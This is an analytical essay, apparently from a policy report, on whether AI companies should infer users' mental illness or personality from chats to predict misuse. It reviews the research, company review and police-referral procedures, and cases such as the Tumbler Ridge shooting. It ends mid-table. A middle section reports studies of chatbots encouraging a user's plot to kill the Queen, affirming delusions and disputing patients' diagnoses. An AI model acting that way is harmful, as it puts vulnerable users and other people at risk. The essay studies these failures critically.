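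A study that asks people whether they have made a sexual deepfake measures conduct, although some will lie. If it asks only whether they would consider making one, it measures willingness, which is a much weaker guide to what they will do. A real link between psychopathy and willingness could therefore be of little help in predicting who will make a deepfake.

Suppose researchers found a correlation of 0.3 between psychopathy scores and the inclination to make sexual deepfakes, a respectable result close to what established tools for predicting violence achieve. Suppose also that both the trait and the inclination follow a bell curve, and that the 1% of users with the strongest inclination make such images.

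If a company somehow knew the psychopathy score of all its 100 million users and flagged the highest tenth, it would catch about 31% of the people who make these images. But they would be only about 3% of the flagged users, or about 300,000 people, and the other 9.7 million would be harmless. This is far more accurate than using diagnoses to look for attackers, mainly because this misuse is much more common, but a high score still would not justify banning anyone.

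The same score might be useful in research. If people who score high on psychopathy are three times as likely as others to make sexual deepfakes, that could help researchers understand why people make them or which warnings are likely to work. A school could use such findings in a lesson for all its pupils without testing any of them.

None of this arithmetic applies to serious misuse, such as helping to build a weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. A similar calculation for serious misuse would require researchers to measure the personalities of a large group of users and then see which of them committed such acts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on the people they banned don't include such a test.

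Personality would also be a poor explanation for much of what they describe. A man who sends romance scams because a gang has taken his passport may not be callous or manipulative, and a police analyst who summarises dissidents' posts may have much the same personality as one who summarises traffic accidents.

### How the two settings differ

Fraud is far more common than lone attacks, so a strong signal of fraud would produce far fewer false alarms for each real case. Misuse of AI for dangerous biology is rare even where investigators have reason to look for it. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

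An AI company can also watch the harmful work as it happens, and when it has that evidence, a guess about the user's personality adds very little. Police who worry about a possible attacker usually depend on what a relative or colleague noticed, and may never see him choose a target or try out a weapon. When someone uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the company has the software. Anthropic notes that it can sometimes see a propaganda campaign while its organisers are still planning it, whereas a social network usually sees only the finished posts.

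Sometimes, though, the conduct looks innocent. The instructions behind the fake dating profiles read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nobody could tell from a single conversation that the users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find ways around European trade controls, but each request was a mundane one for price quotes or lists of suppliers.

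Intent is hardest to judge in biology, because the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such work, and that companies will need "account and institutional signals" to check that a user is legitimate. This is the best argument in the company's report for considering who a user is. But it supports checking facts that a scientist can document and a reviewer can verify, such as an employer or a research programme. A laboratory's biosafety approval is a much better guide to whether its staff should get help with a virus than their history of depression is.

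Traits are also hard to link to the right person because organised misusers often share, steal or fake accounts. One account used for work on a grant application about relatives of the smallpox virus was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a personality profile of it would have combined their traits. The French-speaking hacker used stolen access keys and mixed the hacking traffic with the real owners' traffic, so profiling one of those accounts could have made an innocent customer look dangerous.

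Creating new accounts is easy too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who used software to register and cancel premium accounts automatically, and others who pooled accounts from several AI companies. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) reports that Google later found campaigns to copy its models in which the operators hid behind stolen logins and fraudulent accounts. A system that profiles users over months has little data on an account that is a day old.

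Even when one person controls an account, that person may write as someone else. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans from varied backgrounds to criticise American data centres. A classifier that judged personality from their writing would have profiled the invented Americans instead of the account holders. Behaviour is harder to disguise completely, though people try. A team of Russian freelancers building software for a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts, eight of which contained only ordinary freelance work.

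The last major difference is motive. Lone attackers usually have a grievance or a cause, and some are in crisis, while a scam worker can be working just for a wage or under threat. If organised misusers resemble any terrorists, they probably resemble those in groups, among whom most researchers have found little mental illness. Fraud rings and terrorist cells have the same reasons to avoid unreliable recruits. This is only an analogy, because nobody in these investigations examined the fraudsters' mental health. If it holds, a classifier that treated mental illness as a warning sign would tend to score professional criminals lower than the customers they steal from.

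### When a chatbot reinforces a delusion

The best argument for considering a user's mental state is that a chatbot could reinforce a delusion. A person with paranoid beliefs may tell a chatbot that his neighbours are plotting against him. If the chatbot agrees and suggests that he act first, the illness and the chatbot could together cause violence that neither would have caused alone. The fraud cases don't help assess this risk, because this user has no plan to misuse anything when the conversation starts.

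*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) collects 18 reported cases in which chatbots seemed to contribute to severe psychological harm, three of which involved homicide or violence. It describes a user who told an AI companion about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied "we have to find a way" and encouraged the plot over thousands of messages.

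In another case, a 35-year-old man became attached to a chatbot and treated it as a person. When the service changed, he experienced what was described as delusional grief and became aggressive towards his family and the police. His delusion was about the chatbot itself, so his state of mind was directly relevant to the danger.

Neither case proves that the chatbot caused the violence. The man who threatened his family might have become violent over something else, and the user who wanted to kill the Queen might have gone ahead without encouragement. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose their cases because they ended badly, so their collection can't show how many people have similar conversations without hurting anyone.

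The researchers then had a language model turn the 18 cases into 2,160 fictional scenarios covering homicide, psychosis, suicide, depression, anorexia and addiction. In each, a simulated user's condition worsened over three to five stages. Four AI models played the chatbot, and another model judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 37% of the replies as making harm more likely and 53% as making it less likely.

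Those percentages describe how chatbots reply to invented patients, not how real people behave. The judge also saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could have missed the slow build-up of agreement that makes the real cases so worrying, or misread a reply that made sense in context. Still, the simulation is decent evidence that ordinary chatbots often respond badly to people in this state.

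Suppose a company treats signs of psychosis as a reason for suspicion. OpenAI's estimates imply that about half a million people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations with ChatGPT. If 50 of them were heading towards violence (a made-up figure), reporting them all would send the police to about 10,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. Many of those harmless people would be frightened and unwell, and some already believe that the authorities are watching them.

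The company can protect the same half-million people without working out which 50 are dangerous. It can train the chatbot not to agree that the neighbours are plotting, to question the belief gently and to suggest talking to a doctor or someone the user trusts. Such a reply might prevent an attack, and for everyone else it would usually be harmless and might well be useful. The company also controls what the chatbot says, whereas it can do very little about the user's illness.

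Protecting users also matters for their own sake, because they can be the ones at risk. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe chatbots that told people with well-managed schizophrenia that their diagnoses were wrong, after which some relapsed. They also describe teenagers who killed themselves after confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that offered sympathy but did not direct them to help.

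This approach has drawbacks. A chatbot that too readily treats statements as signs of delusion will insult people who have unusual religious beliefs or whose neighbours really are harassing them. Users who dislike being questioned can switch to a less careful product. Gentle questioning is also not enough once someone has named a victim and started to discuss how to reach them.

At that point the plan itself gives the company a reason to consider the danger to other people. Thousands of messages about killing the Queen would justify a human review whether or not the user had a diagnosis. The user's beliefs could then help the reviewer judge how urgent the case was. A man who thinks an AI companion has ordered him to kill may be less likely to drop the idea on his own, and the company can make sure its chatbot stops giving the order.

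## Can mental illness or personality be read from chats?

The calculations so far assumed that a company knows which users have a psychiatric diagnosis or a callous personality. In practice, it would have to infer this from what they type. Language models can do that better than chance, but they make many mistakes. These traits already predict poorly who will cause harm, and the mistakes make the predictions worse.

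### How a model turns text into a score

The simplest method is to count words. Research on social media has linked depression to frequent use of "I" and "me" and of absolute words such as "always" and "never". A program can count these words in someone's messages, learn from past cases how much weight to give each count, and combine the counts into a probability of depression.

A newer method adapts a large language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number, such as a depression score. Engineers then train the model on conversations from people whose scores they already know. They can also skip the training and ask an ordinary chatbot to rate the writer.

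Researchers usually score depression with a questionnaire called the PHQ-9. People rate how often each of nine symptoms, such as tiredness or low mood, has bothered them over the past two weeks, on a scale from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression. The PHQ-8 is the same questionnaire without the question about suicidal thoughts.

Most researchers measure personality with the "Big Five" traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). Low agreeableness comes closest to the callousness a company might worry about, but none of the five measures willingness to hurt people.

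### What counts as the right answer

Researchers can measure a detector's accuracy only by comparing its results with an independent answer. They can check the age estimates described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) against birth certificates, but nothing equivalent exists for depression.

A diagnosis from a clinician who has examined the person is probably the best standard available, although psychiatrists sometimes disagree, as they did over Anders Breivik. Questionnaires are cheaper and more common in this research. They measure recent symptoms, and they depend on people answering honestly and carefully.

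The weakest standard is another person's impression of the text. *DepressLLM* (2025), a paper on detecting depression from personal narratives, criticises earlier studies for often relying on human judgements of social-media posts. If volunteers label a post "depressed" because it sounds sad, a detector trained on their labels will learn to find sad posts. It may score well in tests while revealing little about who is ill.

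### Depression in chat histories

Researchers were already looking for signs of depression in social-media posts by 2013. In studies of Facebook posts and text messages, predicted scores correlated modestly with self-reported scores (0.29 to 0.39). Two studies from 2026 used conversations with chatbots instead.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, studied 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who donated their ChatGPT histories and filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. The 195 who scored 10 or more used about 31 first-person words such as "I" per 1,000 words, compared with 25 for the other participants, and held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7%. These are group averages, and plenty of people without depression write about themselves late at night.

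The best detector based on word use flagged 48.7% of the people above the threshold, and 34.1% of all the people it flagged were above it. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 184 of the 571 people below the threshold, a false positive rate of 32%. Its AUC was 0.59, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Sehgal and colleagues judge this too weak for screening. They tested the detector on people it had not been trained on, but the training and test participants came from the same pool of volunteers, so its accuracy in a new group is unknown.

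Tieleman, Bell and colleagues got much better results in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026). They studied 3,953 users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, who had filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, before their first conversation. A fine-tuned language model estimated each user's score from the first week of chats. Among 422 users not included in its training data, the model flagged 92% of those scoring 10 or more and wrongly flagged 36% of the others. The AUC was 0.88, and the estimates were off by about four points on average.

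Part of the improvement probably comes from what people discuss. Ash users talk about their mood and sleep, while many ChatGPT users want help with email or code. But Tieleman and colleagues also used a far more powerful model than a word counter, so a better detector might work well on ChatGPT histories too.

The Ash result may not carry over to ordinary users, because 82% of the people in the study scored 10 or more. The model was trained on few people in good mental health, and it put only one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the right category. If its error rates stayed the same in a population where a quarter of people score 10 or more, as in Sehgal and colleagues' sample, only about 47% of the people it flagged would score that high, compared with 91% in the Ash test. Tieleman and colleagues, who all work for the company that makes Ash, write that the model would need to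 be tested on other platforms before being used on wider populations.

Users' questionnaire answers also contain errors. Tieleman and colleagues had a second language model compare 750 users' answers with their conversations, and it found direct contradictions in 10.1% of cases. For example, a user might report no trouble sleeping but describe a bad night in conversation. Among users with minimal scores, the figure was 33.3%. Some of the detector's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the questionnaire answers, although the second model could also have misjudged what users meant.

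Asking people directly works better than guessing from their chats. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a chatbot that openly asks users the PHQ-9 questions. Among 132 adults in Britain and China, its scores agreed closely with those from a form the same people filled in themselves (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A company could do this to offer help, but users would have good reason to lie if an honest answer might make them a suspect.

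### Personality from chats, interviews and diaries

The evidence on personality is more mixed. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained models to sort each person into one of three categories for each Big Five trait, and several models beat guessing. For extraversion, accuracy was 44% above the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline were one in three, the model would have been right about 48% of the time.

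The best accuracy was 61%, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), a news report on the same research. How good that is depends on how people are spread across the three categories. If 55% of them were in the middle one, a program that always answered "middle" would be right 55% of the time without reading any chats. Predictions were more accurate with longer chat histories, so a company would know most about its most frequent users.

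Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had three language models with no special training rate the personalities of 555 American adults from interviews about their recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the ratings with the results of a ten-question personality test, and the highest correlation for any Big Five trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. One model gave nearly the same ratings when it rated the same people three times, and a company could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

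The best evidence for reading personality from text comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven commercial language models score people's personalities from their spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched people's ratings of themselves about as well as established benchmarks do, such as ratings by people who know them. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best. The scores also helped predict everyday behaviour and mental health.

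That impressive result suggests that Zhu and colleagues' weak correlations partly reflect their particular models or very short test. But Wright and colleagues studied diaries and streams of thought, which probably reveal far more than requests to fix a spreadsheet, and they predicted ordinary daily life rather than misuse.

Studies also differ on which traits are easiest to detect. Desmarais reports that the ChatGPT study did particularly well on agreeableness and emotional stability but struggled with conscientiousness. *FACET* (2026), which estimated personality from interviews about people's lives, did best on openness, explaining about a third of the differences between people, and was weak on agreeableness and neuroticism. A company that wanted to measure agreeableness would therefore have little idea in advance how well a detector would work on its users. *FACET* describes its models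 as unsuitable for decisions about individuals, including psychological profiling.

### How errors weaken a trait that was already weak

In the earlier comparison, 40% of attackers and 25% of other people had a psychiatric diagnosis, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6. That ratio assumes we know exactly who has a diagnosis. Inferring diagnoses from chats introduces errors, which make the two groups look more alike.

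Suppose a detector for mental illness had the same error rates as Sehgal and colleagues' detector for depression. Among 1,000 attackers, 400 are ill, and the detector flags 49% of them (about 195). It also flags 32% of the 600 who are well (about 193). Among 1,000 other people, it flags about 122 of the 250 who are ill and 241 of the 750 who are well. In total, it flags 388 of the attackers and 363 of the other people, so the likelihood ratio falls from 1.6 for illness itself to 1.07 for being flagged.

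In general, let *a* be the share of attackers with the trait and *b* the share of other people with it. For a detector with sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *q*,

remaining likelihood ratio = (*as* + (1 − *a*)*q*) / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*q*)

The table applies this formula to the earlier example of 100 attackers among 100 million users.

| How the company learns who is ill | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio left | Harmless people flagged per attacker |
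|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect list | 100% | 0% | 1.6 | 625,000 |
| Users who mention a diagnosis (assumed rates) | 20% | 1% | 1.5 | 669,000 |
| A detector as accurate as Tieleman and colleagues' | 92% | 36% | 1.17 | 856,000 |
| A detector as accurate as Sehgal and colleagues' | 49% | 32% | 1.07 | 936,000 |
| Picking users at random | – | – | 1.0 | 1,000,000 |

Counting only users who mention a diagnosis would preserve most of the signal, because few healthy people would claim one, but it would flag only about nine of the 100 attackers. A more accurate detector would also help, but it could not raise the ratio above the original 1.6 if its errors were equally common among attackers and everyone else.

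That condition might not hold if a detector mistook angry writing for illness and future attackers wrote more angrily than other people. Its flags could then identify future attackers better than a true diagnosis would. But the useful signal would be the anger, and the company would do better to look for threats directly.

Depression is also a poor choice of illness to screen for. It was less common among the terrorist offenders whom Corner, Gill and Mason studied than among the public, so even a perfect depression detector might flag offenders less often than other people. Schizophrenia was more common among the offenders, at 8.5% compared with about 1% of the public, a likelihood ratio of 8.5. Suppose a detector caught 90% of people with schizophrenia and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else. It would flag 12.2% of the offenders and 5.9% of the public, and the ratio would drop to 2.1. False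 positives lower the ratio more when a trait is rare, because most of the people flagged in the general public don't have it.

Personality scores also predict less well when they are estimated from text. In the previous section's hypothetical example, psychopathy had a correlation of 0.3 with the inclination to make sexual deepfakes, and the most psychopathic tenth of users included 31% of the people who made them. If a company had to estimate psychopathy from text, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.25 with the real scores, the correlation with the inclination would fall to 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075. The tenth of users with the highest estimates would then include about 14% of the people who made deepfakes, compared with 10% for a tenth picked at random.

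### The people a mental-health feature would mark first

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, so these percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, including some of the same people, might be unusually emotionally attached to ChatGPT.

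No newer estimate for all users seems to be public, though OpenAI has since released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

These estimates are uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose 0.03% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system recognised all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.04% of everyone else. OpenAI would then report 0.07%, and about 320,000 of the 560,000 people flagged would have been flagged by mistake. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a lot, and it doesn't publish the system's error rates.

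OpenAI had clinicians review more than 1,800 of its models' replies in serious mental-health situations. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Because the review assessed replies, it doesn't show how often the system is right about a user's condition.

Medical records wouldn't solve the problem either. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of patients with "AI psychosis" (psychosis that seems connected with chatbot use) were having their first episode. A company that checked its users for a history of psychosis would have missed most of them. A system that read their chats might have noticed signs of psychosis, but only once those signs appeared in their writing.

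### Who else would be misread

People often ask chatbots about someone else. A mother may want to know whether the voices her son hears are a symptom of schizophrenia, and a psychiatrist may ask about the same symptom ten times a week. A researcher may paste in hundreds of posts from an extremist forum. A novelist may write a murderer's diary in the first person, which could be impossible to tell from a confession from the text alone.

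The design of some software makes this mistake more likely. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reproduces instructions for sorting ChatGPT messages by the kind of personal information they contain, including mental state. The basic rule, which allows exceptions, is "Whatever the user asks about is about them". This may be a sensible shortcut for estimating how much personal information people reveal overall, but if it were used to judge one user, it would attribute her son's symptoms to the mother unless an exception covered her.

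The time of day when people chat can also be misleading. Sehgal and colleagues point out that people may use ChatGPT at night because they work shifts or look after someone.

Detectors may misread autistic people and people writing in a second language in other ways. An autistic user might write bluntly and at length about a single subject, which a system could mistake for coldness or obsession. Someone with a limited English vocabulary might often use words like "always" and "never", which a word counter would treat as a sign of depression. These are guesses based on how the detectors work, and researchers would need to test them.

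Accuracy can differ by race. In a 2024 study cited by Tieleman and colleagues, Rai and colleagues trained a model to predict depression from White people's Facebook posts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with White participants' questionnaire scores but only 0.13 with Black participants' scores, so the model was almost useless for Black participants. Training on a more varied group might narrow the gap, but researchers also need enough people from each group to check whether it does. Only 12 of the Black participants in Sehgal and colleagues' study scored above the threshold, so correctly flagging one more or one fewer of them would change the detector's measured sensitivity for Black participants by about eight percentage points.

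Women made up 58% of the people above the threshold in that study and 43% of those below it. A detector trained on such data could learn to associate depression with the way women tend to write. It would then flag too many healthy women and miss too many depressed men.

### Measuring the chatbot instead

A company that wants to protect vulnerable users can avoid many of these problems by examining what its chatbot writes. Six Microsoft researchers propose this in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, November 2026). They argue that nobody can reliably tell from a single exchange whether a user is being harmed, because harm depends on the user's circumstances and may develop over many conversations. Their system looks for eight kinds of risky reply.

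In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. In the others, it encourages the user to stay because it needs them, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with them whatever the evidence, or helps them invade someone else's privacy.

A simple classifier first picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then checks them. On replies that a person had labelled, an average of 86% of the system's flags were correct, and it caught 76% of the risky replies. It flagged 1.5% of 10,066 replies sampled from ordinary conversations, compared with 14.9% of replies in 705 conversations linked to delusions. In the conversations linked to delusions, risky replies tended to cluster. For example, after a reply in which the chatbot encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same.

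A false alarm in this system is an error about a chatbot's reply, so the company can correct the chatbot without treating anyone as a suspect. The evidence is still early. The system was trained mostly on artificial conversations, and one person provided the human labels. Role-play may also cause errors. When a language model alone checked conversations from a companion app, it flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body, and most of those contained role-play stage directions. Akpinar and colleagues also haven't shown that the eight behaviours lead to harm.

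The list of eight behaviours also has gaps. If a chatbot agrees that the neighbours are plotting, its reply might not count as risky, because it has not promised to agree regardless of the evidence. The system also can't replace checks for misuse, because none of the eight behaviours occurs when someone asks for help with an attack and the chatbot politely refuses.

Ignoring what users write doesn't fully protect their privacy, either. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies alone contained some information about whether a user had symptoms of depression, so a company could still profile people from stored replies. Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting the results, restricting access to them and deleting them when they are no longer needed. They also warn against using the results to judge particular users.

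## How do AI companies judge dangerous users now?

OpenAI has published its procedure for deciding whether a ChatGPT user may be about to hurt someone. The procedure lists what users write and do as inputs, but no diagnoses or personality scores. However, OpenAI asks mental-health experts to help with its hardest decisions and keeps the criteria for them private, so psychological information may play a part that outsiders can't see.

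### From an automated flag to a police report

Software first scans users' messages and behaviour. OpenAI uses classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. In November 2026 it added a tool to detect child sexual abuse material, along with interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

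Trained staff then assess each flagged account or conversation, considering the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI wants people to do this because software can detect a possible sign of danger without establishing what the user meant. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or send the case for a closer look.

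Human review is probably the biggest bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. A mental-health flag would send such a team far more cases than it could review. About 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a reviewer could assess 100 people a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need about 1,100 reviewers for those users alone.

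When reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to ban the user immediately. It may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI does not report most bans for violence to the police.

The few cases that point to serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation. Staff rate the overall risk using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria", and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. This resembles the structured judgement that threat assessors use. OpenAI did not publish the criteria with the procedure, so readers can't tell whether any concern mental illness. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, means or time.

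### Where psychological information could enter

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators used to focus on problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI now looks for distress as well, mainly to offer help. ChatGPT gives users details of crisis services, and OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents if its system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress.

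The same conversation can suggest both distress and danger to others, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it separates the two. Its safety summaries, short notes that carry warnings from one chat into later ones, cover both self-harm and harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so OpenAI is probably storing some mistakes. It describes the notes as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies but doesn't say whether staff who review threats can see them. A note that a user felt suicidal last week could help a reviewer judge a threat, but it could also lead the reviewer to mistake a tasteless joke for a plan.

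Mental-health experts could prevent some police referrals. A forensic psychiatrist knows that most people with psychosis never attack anyone, and may be better than an ordinary reviewer at recognising a frightened person who needs treatment. Using these experts therefore doesn't necessarily make a diagnosis count against the user, but outsiders can't tell whether they prevent more referrals than they encourage.

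### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic also uses automated flags and human review, judging by a Florida arrest report from September 2026. Investigators wrote that its platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that a human team reviewed the severe statements in that case and reported them (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). The investigators may have been simplifying when they wrote "key phrases", since Anthropic describes using classifiers and summaries of a whole account.

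Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This test is broader than OpenAI's because it includes property and doesn't require imminent harm. Dellinger's *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (2026) quotes a narrower exception in Anthropic's policy on government requests, for emergencies that may cause imminent physical harm or death. These rules don't explain how Anthropic's reviewers decide that a threat is serious, or whether a user's apparent mental state affects the decision.

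Google's threat reports also describe conduct, such as registering accounts automatically. But they cover hackers, so they reveal little about how the company would treat a user who threatened to kill someone.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had discussed scenarios involving gun violence. Some staff were alarmed enough to consider telling the police, but the company decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI banned the account instead.

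The user also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching people who return after a ban had missed. In February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the user, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before dying by suicide. This is the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then told the police about it.

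OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Reviewers considered referring the account to police in June 2025 but did not find "credible and imminent planning". She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. If OpenAI found the account today, it would report it under the new criteria.

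She also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence.

Reviewers can see signs of planning in a conversation, such as a question about a building's exits, but to judge risk they have to estimate what a person will do. The new criteria no longer require a target or a date, so reviewers must base that estimate on something else. They could use other behaviour, such as an obsession with earlier attackers that deepens over several weeks, or an impression that the user is unstable. Relying on that impression would bring traits into the decision without anyone listing them as an input.

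The change is still reasonable, because only about a quarter of the active shooters in the FBI's study had leaked an intent to harm a particular target. A company that waits for a named victim will miss most of them. More flexible criteria should catch more real attackers, but companies will also report more people who would never have acted.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which seems to mean before the shooting. OpenAI had already banned the account by then, and she did not mention any review of old cases. If it had reviewed the accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have reported this one in time. That depends on when the new criteria took effect, which she did not say.

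### What other signals would have added

The second account was the most promising behavioural signal. If OpenAI had connected it with the banned one, reviewers would have had a reason to look again at someone who had already alarmed them. But returning after a ban would be a weak sign if most banned users come back simply because they miss using ChatGPT. O'Leary did not describe what the user wrote on the second account, so it may or may not have been worse.

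The value of a mental-health signal is easier to estimate, at least roughly. The table shows how much each sign would raise the chance of an attack, using a made-up starting figure of one attacker in every 1,000 users who cause this much concern.

| Extra sign | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1% |
| A psychiatric diagnosis | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| Suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past year | 8 | 0.8% |
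| A request for the floor plan of a particular school | 100 (assumed) | 9% |

The ratios of 1.6 and 8 come from comparisons with the general public, so both signs would probably add less information about people whose chats already alarm a reviewer. Still, some of OpenAI's staff seem to have been undecided, and a recent suicidal crisis might reasonably have settled the decision for such a reviewer, though a diagnosis from years earlier should not have. O'Leary's letter doesn't discuss the user's mental health, so it is unclear whether either sign appeared in the chats.

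It would be fairer to judge OpenAI's decision by how many of the people it banned for similar conversations in mid-2025 went on to hurt someone than by the one outcome we now know. If it banned thousands and only one did, reporting them all would have sent the police to thousands of harmless people. A police visit eight months before the attack might also have found nothing to act on.

### Two police reports in Florida

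A case from Florida gives stronger support for police referrals. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst began telling ChatGPT about a recent break-up, and soon wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her with flowers in the car park of a gym, and shooting her and then himself if she rejected him (Lopez, *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, 2026).

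After a Florida man described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. An officer who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting. Detectives then linked his chats to anonymous messages the woman had been getting. He had been harassing her from a series of app-generated phone numbers, and she had not gone to the police, partly because she hoped it wouldn't get worse. Without OpenAI's report, the police might have learned of him only after an attack. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges, and the judge gave him eight years' probation.

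His background would have made him look safe, because he had graduated with honours, had worked at Goldman Sachs and had no criminal record. His lawyer blamed "a very difficult mental health episode", but the messages already specified a victim, a place, a method and a deadline, so a reviewer could see the danger without knowing about his mental health. Information about his mental health became more useful at sentencing, when the court ordered a mental-health evaluation and a programme for abusers.

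Even in this case, where the stalking was real, it's uncertain how close he came to killing anyone. He told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates his statement of intent to March, while the sheriff's office received the messages in May. If those dates are right, his own deadline had passed without an attack.

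Anthropic had much less information about the Florida woman who confided in Claude. Early on 26 September 2026, the 30-year-old allegedly wrote that she was about to "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's reviewers alerted the police, and deputies arrested her at home. The sheriff said she later told deputies that she uses AI like a "diary". The court set her arraignment for 2 November.

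She had named a target and claimed to have a weapon, so Anthropic could act on what she wrote without guessing at her personality. But apart from the gun, the two messages contain no sign of preparation, and people often write in a diary about things they would never do. The police could check facts that Anthropic couldn't, such as whether she had a new gun or had been watching the building.

The charge against her concerns the written threat itself, so a conviction would show that she made the threat, not that she would have carried it out. When the flagged message is also the alleged crime, an arrest mostly confirms that the message existed, which makes arrest counts a weak measure of the accuracy of police referrals.

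### The limits OpenAI announced in October 2026

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced new restrictions on ChatGPT, to begin rolling out within a few weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) summarises the restrictions, which combine rules about requests, behaviour and traits.

| What triggers the rule | What happens | What the trigger describes |
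|---|---|---|
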